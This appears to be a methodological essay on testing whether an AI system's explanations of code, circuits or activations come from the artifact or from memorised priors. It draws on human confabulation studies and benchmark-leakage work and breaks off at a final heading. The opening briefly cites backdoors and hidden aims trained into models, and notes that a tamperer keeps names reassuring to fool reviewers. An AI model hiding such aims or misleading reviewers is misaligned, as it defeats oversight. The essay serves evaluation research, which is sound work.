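# How to test whether an AI's explanation comes from the artifact or from prior knowledge

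## When an explanation comes from the artifact and when from memory

AI systems now routinely explain technical artifacts to people. A language model might summarise a program for a programmer who did not write it, or describe what part of another model does. Here, the explainer is the system that produces the explanation, and the artifact is what it explains, which can be a program, a model, a part of a model, or the activity inside a model while it runs. The explainer can work out what the artifact does, or it can describe what artifacts of that kind usually do, drawing on the enormous amount of code and research in its training data. Because most artifacts are ordinary, both methods often produce the same true explanation, so checking that the explanation is true will not show which method the explainer used. The difference matters most to people who are looking for a problem, such as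 a bug, a backdoor, or a hidden aim that someone has trained into a model.

### A function with misleading names

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a small case in which the two routes come apart. (It came out of CHIVE, their automated pipeline for finding odd model behaviour and testing its causes.) The artifact is a 50-line script that animates rain, and the explainer is Gemma-3-27B, an open model that Google released in 2025. The script contains this function:

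```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a fraction that is at least 0 and less than 1. In the call `randomNum(10, 2)` the function multiplies that fraction by 10, which gives a number from 0 up to but not including 10. `Math.floor` rounds this down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation put the range at 2 to 9. (In general the function returns whole numbers from min to max + min − 1, so the parameter with the name max is not a maximum at all.)

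Gemma's wrong answer would be correct for a different function, the one most people would expect from the names max and min. To get a random number between two bounds, programmers commonly multiply by max − min, but this script multiplies by max. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the common version multiplies by 8, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 7, and adds 2, so it returns 2 to 9.

On the original prompt the error turned up in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating agent (a language model that plans and runs experiments, here Claude Opus 4.6) then renamed the parameters a and b, left everything else alone and sampled again. This time the error turned up in 1 of 30. The agent tried other edits as well:

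| Edit to the prompt | Responses that misstated the range |
|---|---|
| None (max, min) | 87% |
| Function shown alone, without the rain script | 93% |
| Comment added that explains both parameters | 73% |
| Parameters renamed upper, lower | 57% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |
| Parameters renamed range, offset | 20% |
| Only max renamed (a, min) | 17% |
| Parameters renamed multiplier, offset | 10% |
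| Only min renamed (max, offset) | 7% |
| Parameters renamed a, b | 3% |

Showing Gemma the function alone did not reduce the error rate, so the rain script was not the cause. Adding a comment that explicitly defined max as a multiplier and min as an offset lowered the rate by about four responses in thirty, too few to be sure it had any effect. Asking for bugs roughly halved the rate. The effect of the names varied by degree. Gemma still made the error more than half the time with upper and lower, which also suggest bounds, but replacing just one of the original names removed most of the errors.

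The scoring was lenient in one respect. A response that never mentioned a range counted as free of the error, so the 3% for a and b is a rate of misstatements, and it does not follow that the other 97% got the range right. Still, inability to do the arithmetic looks like a poor explanation of the error. According to the agent's write-up, Gemma went through the steps correctly, multiplying, rounding down and adding, and then usually gave a range that contradicted them. (Gemma-3-27B is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may well get this function right.)

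### Dependence and truth

Gemma's answer lacked grounding. An explanation is grounded when it depends on what the artifact does, so that the explanation would change if the artifact worked differently.

The phrase "what the artifact does" matters because Gemma's answer did depend on two names in the script, and renaming a parameter throughout a function doesn't change the function's behaviour. A grounded statement of the range should stay the same when the names change and differ when the arithmetic changes. The agent's edits tested only the first condition, since none of them changed the arithmetic.

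If someone corrected the function so that it multiplies by max − min, Gemma would probably still answer 2 to 9. That answer would now be true, even though Gemma had produced it in the same way as before. So a true answer is evidence that Gemma worked through the code only where a guess would have been different. In Gemma's answer about the original function, the lower end, 2, is correct, but anyone guessing from the names would also have picked 2, so only the upper end helps distinguish working through the code from guessing.

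It also makes more sense to ask whether a single claim is grounded than whether a whole explanation is. Gemma's step-by-step description matched the code, but the summary after it did not.

### Three sources of content

An explanation can come from how the artifact works, from surface cues, or from memory. Surface cues are names, comments, task descriptions and nearby text that suggest what the artifact does without determining it. Memory, or prior knowledge, is whatever the explainer could say about the artifact without seeing it, because its training data included the same artifact, a published account of it, or many similar artifacts.

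In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, the explanation seems to come almost entirely from memory. A user pasted in the output of a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into something like source code, and Gemma wrongly explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to prevent compiler optimisations. Decompilers produce such expressions when a program treats one type of data as another. Gemma gave the same answer when all signs of the decompiler were removed from the snippet, so the expression itself, rather than the surrounding output, brings up this stock explanation.

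Cues and memory usually work together, as they did in the rain script. Readers can learn something about a range from the names max and min only if they have met many functions that use them as bounds. They have no such association with a and b.

An explainer still needs memory. To get from the rain script to "2 to 11", a reader must know that `Math.random()` returns a fraction from 0 up to 1, which is part of the definition of JavaScript and isn't stated in the script. Human experts rely on far more than definitions. Soloway and Ehrlich's *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* reported two studies that support the view that expert programmers know many "plans", generic program fragments that carry out familiar sequences of steps, and conventions for combining them. An expert who recognises a plan can skip much of the line-by-line work.

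Names are part of this too, and in ordinary code they are good evidence, though not as good as programmers like to think. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from working software, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the six methods, the original names brought no significant benefit because they were poor or even misleading.

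An explainer always uses prior knowledge, so a test should check whether the explanation would have been different if the artifact had been different.

An explanation reconstructed from memory describes the typical artifact, so it does well on typical artifacts but fails on unusual ones. The function in the rain script is arguably a bug, since its parameter names imply bounds that the code does not keep to. In most cases, Gemma would have given a reviewer a description of the function without the bug. Tampering makes the problem worse, because someone who hides a backdoor in a program has every reason to keep the names and comments reassuring. Both the cues and the memory they bring up then point to the harmless version. Decompiled code has often lost its original names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) lists all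 these among the conditions in which a model that relies on names may become unreliable, and reports such reliance in every model tested.

Misleading names also fool people, though perhaps not everyone. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, cite an earlier experiment in which students predicted the output of short functions. With misleading names, beginners' accuracy fell from 34% to 26%, while the most experienced group's rose from 40% to 56%. The experiment had only 50 students, so the rise may be noise.

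### Three kinds of explainer

The simplest explainers are models that explain source code. The model takes the program as text in its prompt and produces an explanation as text, and anyone who can run the program can check what it does. Gemma in the rain script is an example.

The other two kinds explain AI models, so some terms need defining. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. The model computes in layers, each taking in what the previous layer produced. Activations are the lists of numbers that the layers compute for a particular input, so they change with every text. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights and can give the model new facts or habits. When the artifact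 is itself an AI model, this report calls it the target model.

Some explainers are agents that run experiments on a model's components. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one on Claude Opus 4.1 and describe it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The agent is given a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task, and studies its attention heads, small units within a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. One of the circuits, in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 Small, makes the model add "Mary" to a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John handed a drink to".

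HYVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), also starts from a circuit that someone else has already located. It studies each component in rounds. In each round it looks at the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can look up which earlier tokens a head attends to, or translate the activations at some layer into the words the model would predict from them. It can also replace a component's output with that component's output on a different sentence and see how the model's answer changes. On average, HYVE used 14.2 of these calls over 4.5 rounds before settling on a description.

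Free-text descriptions are hard to score automatically, so researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to compare each one with a reference. Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 match each of the agent's descriptions to one of the roles that human researchers had published for that circuit. The judge, as a language model, also has prior knowledge of its own.

Activation verbalizers are the third kind. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers, called oracles, that answer questions. The user runs the target model on some text and collects its activations from one layer. The user then writes the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens, and a question, such as whether the text is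 positive in tone. Early in the oracle's computation, the software adds one collected activation at each placeholder, rescaled to match the size of the oracle's own activation there. The oracle then generates an answer as it would for any other prompt.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder, which explains an activation without needing a question about it. Its verbalizer writes a description of a single activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

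It is especially hard to tell where a verbalizer's answer comes from. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a target model that has processed a text about someone called Alice, and a verbalizer that is asked which country she comes from. The verbalizer may find the country in the target model's activations, or it may recover only that the text mentioned Alice and add the country from its own knowledge. If both models learned the same facts in training, the two routes give the same answer. Li and colleagues call the second kind of answer unfaithful, even when it is accurate, because it conveys nothing about the target model beyond its input text.

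### The four combinations

Since truth and dependence are separate, an explanation can have both, either one, or neither. Each combination turns up in practice.

| | Depends on what the artifact does | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | An activation oracle names the secret word that fine-tuning put into a model | Claude lists the parts of GPT-2 Small's circuit without running an experiment |
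| **False** | A verbalizer names a king of the right dynasty whom the text never mentions | Gemma gives the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 |

The secret words come from 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each model gives hints about a word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever stating it. The oracle received activations from prompts that did not contain the word and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that uses the model's internals. Although 21% is low, the secret word differed from model to model, so guessing the same word every time could not have done well across all 20. The correct answers must therefore depend substantially on the activations.

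When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the circuit for Mary and John, it listed the attention heads by layer and number, with the role of each. Claude had learned these details in training, from published experiments that other people ran on GPT-2 Small. If someone had altered the copy of GPT-2 under study just before the question, the list would have been the same. An explanation is therefore grounded only if it depends on the explainer's own access to the particular artifact being explained.

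Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizers sometimes produce plainly false claims about the input text, which they call confabulation. These claims tend to keep to the text's theme. In one of their examples, the description of a passage that refers to a historical dynasty may mention a particular king whom the passage doesn't name. The dynasty presumably came from the activation and the king from the verbalizer's general knowledge, so the claim depends partly on the activation. Other false claims have no visible connection to the input. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description includes a quotation about wearing a white jacket that does not appear in the text.

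Human researchers also produce explanations of this mixed sort. One group had studied a head in the small language model Pythia-160M and labelled it a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label would still pass a test of grounding alone, because it came from work on the actual model. An evaluator therefore also needs to check explanations for accuracy.

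## What experiments on human confabulation teach about test design

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbalizers' invented claims confabulations, a term from psychiatry. In the late 1880s the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients, with what is now called Korsakoff's syndrome, who could talk sensibly with a visitor and a few minutes later had no memory of the visit. A patient who has spent weeks on a ward may answer a question about yesterday by describing a day at the office. The patient has nothing to gain from the story and seems to believe it, and parts of it are often real memories from another time. Around 1900, psychiatrists writing in German began to call such accounts confabulations.

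Asking the patient whether the memory is real doesn't help much, because even in healthy people memories carry no reliable label of their source. People have to infer the source, and *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) reviews how they do it. A memory of something seen usually has more colour, sound and setting than a memory of something imagined, which includes more of the effort of imagining it. People judge mostly by these qualities, so they make mistakes when they imagined something vividly or inferred it without effort. For example, someone may remember locking the front door when they only meant to lock it.

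An AI explainer's claim to have read the code can't settle whether its explanation came from the code, because the claim itself needs testing. Experimental psychologists dealt with this problem in people by setting up situations where they knew, independently of the speaker, what a true account had to include or what information the speaker lacked.

### A cause the experimenter knows

In the 1970s two psychologists at the University of Michigan ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop. They invited 52 passers-by to say which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, yet people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described the study, they reported that nobody gave position as a reason. Asked directly whether position could have mattered,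 nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The finding was an accident. The two had been trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments.)

In the general design that Wilson and Nisbett later described, the experimenter changes one component of a situation, records how people respond, and then asks them what effect the component had. The experimenter checks their reports against the component's real effect, found by comparing people who were exposed to it with people who were not.

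People's reports missed real influences and also claimed influences that had no detectable effect. In another of the Michigan studies, 152 students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the episode's emotional impact (less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale), but 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had added to the impact.

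Even a report that names the right cause can be a guess. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. The hard solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and most then found the solution within 45 seconds. When questioned persistently, slightly less than a third credited this hint. Maier had first given some people a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of those people said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. Without the useless hint as a check, the people who credited the real one would have seemed to know what had helped them.

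One of the studies came with a way to count such guesses. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the rate of the intended answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nisbett and Wilson then calculated an "awareness ratio" for each of the eight intended answers:

awareness ratio = people who said the word pair influenced them ÷ (people who gave the answer after learning the pair − people who gave it without learning the pair)

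Suppose 20 of 100 students who learn the pair say Tide, compared with 10 of 100 who never saw it. The pair then accounts for about 10 of the answers. If 10 students say it influenced them, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 100%, although they may not be the same 10 students it influenced. The real ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pair could account for.

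By the same arithmetic, half of the students who said Tide would have said it anyway, so a student who explained the answer with "My mother uses Tide" may have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson concede this. Their comparisons show that a group's reports are wrong, but not which members gave the wrong ones.

They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to have an influence had none. An evaluator of AI explainers can easily make the same mistake by planting a feature in an artifact and assuming that it drives the behaviour. The evaluator can know that it does only after someone has measured its effect. The label on the Pythia head that Haklay and colleagues checked came from researchers who had studied the head itself, and it still didn't describe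 what the head mostly did.

### An observer with nothing to look at

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by applying common theories about what causes what, rather than by looking inward. For example, when asked why they enjoyed a party, they consider why people generally enjoy parties. If that is right, someone who was never in the situation should give the same explanation as someone who was.

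To test this, Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows had women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details independently: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. A separate group, the observers, never saw the file but answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect their liking for that person.

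The results in the table are correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they have no such relation, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
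| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers knew very well what had influenced their judgement of intelligence, but had almost no idea what had influenced their other judgements. But the observers' guesses about intelligence correlated .98 with the measured effects, so reading the file and making the judgement had given the readers no advantage. The observers could rely on the common knowledge that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent.

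Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than what observers can produce from a general description. The same reasoning underlies the blind baseline, which is the score an AI explainer reaches when the artifact is withheld and everything else is kept. A question is useful only if it leaves room to beat that baseline. Observers were so accurate about intelligence that a reader had almost no room to do better, so even a reader with perfect insight could not have demonstrated it on that question.

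Nisbett and Wilson's discussion of experts suggests further baselines. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say, with at least some accuracy, how much weight they give each indicator when they assess a stock or a patient. But they spent years learning these weights, so before crediting them with insight, Nisbett and Wilson would compare their reports with what they say before seeing the cases, what they believe the average colleague does, and what their teachers told them. An evaluator can similarly ask an AI explainer what it expects the program to do before it sees it, what programs of this kind usually do, and what their documentation says.

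Critics soon objected to this use of observers. Smith and Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a form that no evidence could refute, and had defined causes so that participants could not have access to them. They also criticized the statistics, and their reanalysis of the job-application study found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes.

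The figures in the table are fragile because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail. Averaging can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others like her less, and every reader correctly reported its effect on her, both the average effect and the average report would be close to zero. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the experiment could not measure how the coffee changed her own opinion.

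A later critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that the comparison with observers is confounded. The two groups might agree because neither looked inward and both relied on a common theory. But they might also agree because the readers did look inward and the common theory happened to be true, or because both groups gave the answer the question seemed to suggest.

Nisbett and Wilson have a partial reply in the three lower rows of the table. There the readers agreed with the observers and were wrong, which is hard to explain if they had looked inward and reported what they found. It doesn't rule out that both groups were responding to the question. (Language models, which tend to give the answer a prompt suggests, have this problem too.)

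Tests of AI explainers need only support a weaker conclusion, that an explainer scoring no better with the artifact than without it has given no evidence of reading it. The explainer may still have read the artifact and found what anyone would expect. To find out, the evaluator needs artifacts that someone who hasn't seen them would explain incorrectly.

### A swapped photograph

The Michigan experiments could show only that groups of people were wrong. A team at Lund University in Sweden found a way to show that a particular individual was wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant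 to pick it up and explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

The team kept data from 118 people, covering 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every swap that anyone identified afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference, but people with unlimited time to choose noticed swaps more often than people with two or five seconds. Most of the time, participants looked at a face they had just turned down and explained why they had chosen it, which the team called choice blindness.

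Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found no difference between those explanations and the others in emotional engagement, level of detail or certainty, or in how often people laughed or could give no reason. The average length was 38 characters after a swap and 33 without one. People did question their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of the reports. The style of an explanation therefore reveals little about whether it is confabulated, and an evaluator who trusts an AI's explanation because it is specific and confident is relying on qualities that did not distinguish explanations given after a swap from the others here.

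Content that fitted only one of the two faces did help show where a reason came from. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman but then praised her dark hair must have been talking about the photograph in hand. Another, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled, so that reason must have come from the original choice. Johansson and colleagues counted such reports only when all three raters agreed. A remark like "she has a nice face" would suit either woman, so its origin can't be determined, even though it was made about the wrong one. Swapping the object therefore tests only claims that are true of one object and false of the other.

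*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had become famous without starting a research programme. The method also raises a question about ordinary explanations. If people explain real and swapped choices in the same way, perhaps they make up reasons for the real ones too. Johansson and colleagues call this reading radical. Their data can't settle it, because on an ordinary trial the photograph in hand shows the face the person originally chose, so the explanation could be based on either the photograph or the original choice.

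Once people noticed a swap, they became suspicious and watched for the next one, so the team also ran the analysis without any trial that followed a participant's first detection. An evaluator can avoid the same effect by giving an AI explainer each altered artifact in a fresh conversation. The team also described a hypothetical experiment with swapped photographs to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them thought they would have noticed the swaps. This is a reason not to ask an explainer whether it would have spotted a change.

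People can also object to an outcome by mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) arranged for people to reach the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action, and people rejected that outcome with very high confidence. A test that rewards an explainer for objecting to altered artifacts should therefore include unaltered ones, to count how often the explainer objects for no reason.

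### How hard to press the question

The stockings and photographs experiments both rely on people failing to mention something, which is weak evidence that they were unaware of it. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), a review of this kind of research, Newell and Shanks say a measure of awareness should be reliable, come soon after the behaviour, be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows, and concern what actually drove the behaviour. They think the question about the stockings fails on the last point. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and prefers each new one unless it seems worse. If all four pairs are identical, she will choose the last. If she then denies that position mattered, she has described her rule correctly, because position affected her choice only through the order in which she looked, though she is still wrong that the last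 pair was better. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers might have a similar habit of shopping around before settling. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics drew the wrong lesson from the stockings experiment because they misunderstood what introspection should be about.

A tester can make the same mistake with a program by changing one setting, seeing the output change, and marking down every explanation that doesn't mention the setting. Such an explanation may correctly describe the process through which the setting acts. It would be fairer to ask the AI what the program would do if the setting were different.

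Sensitivity is a more serious worry in the photograph experiment. A forced-choice question on every trial, asking people whether this was the face they picked, would probably have revealed more detections. Johansson and colleagues accept this and have no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if the task had been to look for them. But they wanted to study ordinary choice, in which people aren't suspicious and nobody questions them about what they are holding.

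Interviewers questioned participants fairly persistently afterwards. They asked what people thought of the experiment, then whether anything had seemed odd, then whether there had been anything strange about the pictures. Finally, they explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it sort through the photographs. Participants who picked out the right photograph got credit even if they also picked wrong ones. If the interviewers had stopped after the first question about oddness, they would have recorded only one detection.

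Petitmengin and colleagues tested the objection in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013). They repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. The interviewer led them back to the moment of choosing and asked what they had looked at and what happened next, but not why they had chosen as they did. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

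The effect is large, and it shows that people in this experiment had some access to their choices. But I wouldn't infer from it that people normally use that access.

Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people usually don't use that access. The interview may have strengthened the memory of the choice as well as drawing it out.

Gemma's performance on the rain script similarly depended on the question. Asking it to look for bugs roughly halved its error rate. A failure under a casual prompt shows what an explainer does by default, but an evaluator needs more probing questions to find out what it can do. Both are worth measuring, and the default matters because most users will ask casually.

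### A speaker cut off from the facts

In the experiments so far, the experimenters could not be sure what information the speaker had. Studies of split-brain patients come closer to controlling it. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. The left half usually produces speech, and it controls the right hand. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, so an experimenter can show a picture to one half alone.

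*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known test, by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues. The patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. Asked to point to related cards, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow, so it could not know why he had chosen the shovel. When the experimenter asked him to explain his choices, he said "Oh, that's simple" and explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

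The correct answer would have been "I don't know." *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that the patient instead made up a plausible story from background knowledge. The story also used the claw and the two chosen cards, which the speaking hemisphere could see. In the terms used for AI explainers, it combined surface cues with prior knowledge.

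*A little history goes a long way* describes a similar case, in which a patient's right hemisphere could read. When it received the written command to stand up, he stood and said he needed to stretch. But patients do not always produce a fluent story. Another patient, known as Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. According to *Split-Brain*, his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

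The early studies included a useful check. The patient could easily name an object that appeared on the right or that he held in his right hand, so his trouble with objects on the left was not a general inability to see or speak. A test of an AI explainer needs the same check. If the explainer describes a hidden part of a program badly, the result means little until it has described the same part well with the code in view.

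A weakness of split-brain experiments is that, according to accumulating evidence, the separation between the hemispheres is incomplete. *Visual integration across fixation* notes that split-brain patients can detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field, and can report them in speech or with either hand. In that paper's own experiments with a patient called DDC, automatic processing appeared split, but processing seemed unified when he had to approach the task deliberately. These findings don't show that DDC's speaking hemisphere could have described a snow scene, since knowing that something appeared and where is much less than knowing what it was. But experimenters can't assume that information they withheld was inaccessible. Information can leak to an AI explainer in more mundane ways, such as through a file name, an error message or a line in the task description that gives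 away what a hidden function does.

### Books that were not in the office

These designs all ask people to explain something they did, but Brewer and Treyens tested what people remembered of a room. In *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places* (1981), they had people wait for 35 seconds in what appeared to be a graduate student's office, then took them elsewhere and unexpectedly asked what they had seen. The office contained a desk and a chair, as one would expect, but no books. Nine of the 30 people who wrote down what they remembered listed books.

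The absent books work as a test because the right answer differs from the expected one. If there had been books on the shelf, the same nine people would have been correct, and nobody could have told whether they had noticed the books. A complete test also needs an absent item that nobody expects, such as a toaster. If people list books but never a toaster, their error is better explained by expectations about offices than by general carelessness. Expert programmers reading programs that break the usual conventions are in much the same position, because what they expect differs from what is there.

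The general effect of expectation on memory is less clear. Brewer and Treyens found that people remembered objects better the more they expected them. *Recollections of things schematic* (Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz, 2001), which used a similar office, is one of several studies that instead found better memory for unusual objects. Quent (2022) suggests that both results can hold if memory follows a U-shaped curve, good for very expected and very unexpected objects and worst for those in between. An experiment with only two kinds of object could then favour either kind, depending on where the two fall on the curve. An AI explainer might likewise catch an outrageous alteration and miss a mild one, so a test with only one degree of strangeness could be badly misleading, and it would be better to use several.

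There is another problem with traps of this kind. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out that typical false-memory experiments withhold precisely the thing people most expect, and this can make prior knowledge look mostly harmful. Imagine that 95 of 100 offices contain books. A person who always answers "books" without looking is right 95 times. If the experimenter tests only the other five offices, the same person scores zero. Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. The zero shows that the answer doesn't depend on the office, and the 95 shows how often it will be right in practice. (Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, a method from memory research, combines cases in which two sources agree with cases in which they conflict to estimate the contribution of each.)

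### From people to AI explainers

Each of these designs has a counterpart for AI explainers:

| Control | In the human experiment | In a test of an AI explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause | Four identical pairs of stockings differ only in position | Change one part of an artifact, measure what changes in its behaviour, and check whether the explanation gives that part its due |
| Blind observer | People who never saw the file guess what influenced its readers | Put the same questions to the explainer without the artifact |
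| Swapped object | The experimenter hands over the rejected photograph | Put a different artifact behind the same description, or a different description in front of the same artifact |
| Restricted access | Only the hemisphere that can't speak sees the snow | Hide one part of the artifact and see whether the explainer describes it anyway |
| Expected-but-absent item | An office contains no books | Remove a step that programs of this kind nearly always have, and see whether the explanation includes it |

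The analogy is limited mainly because most of these people were explaining their own choices. The process that led a shopper to the right-most stockings was over in seconds, and no one could inspect it afterward. An AI explainer usually describes something outside itself. Gemma had the whole rain script in its prompt while it wrote its answer, and could have checked any line. Nisbett and Wilson disagreed with Smith and Miller about whether people have access to their own minds, but that question therefore has no bearing on whether a model can read a program. AI researchers can use the controls from these experiments, but the error rates don't apply to AI models. Even the office study, the closest of the five to the AI case, tested people after they had left the room, when they could no longer check what was in it.

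This difference reverses what a changed explanation means. In the photograph test, participants were supposed to explain a choice they had already made, and the photograph was only a cue to it, so those whose reasons fit the new photograph were confabulating. When an evaluator replaces one program with another, the explanation should fit the new program, because that is what the explainer has to explain. A closer equivalent of the photograph swap is to keep the program and change its name or description, which should leave a grounded explanation unchanged.

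Blind observers work better with AI than with people. Nisbett and Bellows had to use different women as observers, because someone who has read a file can't forget it on request, and different people may hold different theories. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a party with a very loud band, which an 18-year-old and a 40-year-old would explain differently. With an AI explainer, the observer can be the same model with the same weights, starting from an empty conversation, and the evaluator can repeat the comparison hundreds of times.

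Activation verbalizers are closer to the human case. A verbalizer can begin as a copy of the model whose activations it describes, so it shares almost all of that model's knowledge and is unusually good at guessing about it. Its reports could therefore be accurate without drawing on the activations, just as the women who read the job application could describe their own judgements accurately without introspection. For a fair comparison, a blind observer would need the same shared knowledge.

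## Asking for the explanation without the artifact

The simplest test of an AI explainer copies the observers in the job-application study, who answered questions about a file they had never seen. The evaluator puts every question to the explainer twice, once with the artifact and once without it, and keeps everything else the same. One judge then scores both sets of answers by the same rules, ideally without knowing which set is which. The difference is the uplift:

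uplift = score with the artifact − score without the artifact

Suppose an explainer answers 78 of 100 questions about some programs correctly when it has the code and 70 when it doesn't. The uplift is 8 points. Reporting only the 78% would let readers assume that the explainer got all of it from the code. With a blind baseline of 70, the uplift could be at most 30 points. The evaluator should also compare the runs question by question, because an uplift of 8 could mean that 8 wrong answers became right with the code, or that 20 became right and 12 right answers became wrong.

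This takes one extra run per question and no altered artifacts, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Datasets that gave away their answers

Language researchers learned the value of this check in 2018 from datasets for natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a system must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. It follows that at least three people are on the dock, but not that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family.

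*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) tested a simple word-counting classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It labelled far more test items correctly than it could have by always choosing the most common label, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns in them. For instance, a worker who needs a sentence that might be true may well invent a motive. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extended the check to ten datasets and recommended it for every future dataset.

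The problem recurred with questions about images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures and videos from six benchmarks and tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, and they tended not to mention that anything was missing. On a separate set of questions without pictures, the tested models confidently described the absent picture more than 60% of the time.

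One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without it, and about a quarter of the questions survived. On the surviving questions of a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% and below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This score understates how much the model uses the images, because the remaining questions are all ones it got wrong without them, so it would score zero if it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers. Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting the difference between accuracy with and without images on the full set, which avoids this distortion.

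### What to withhold and what to leave in

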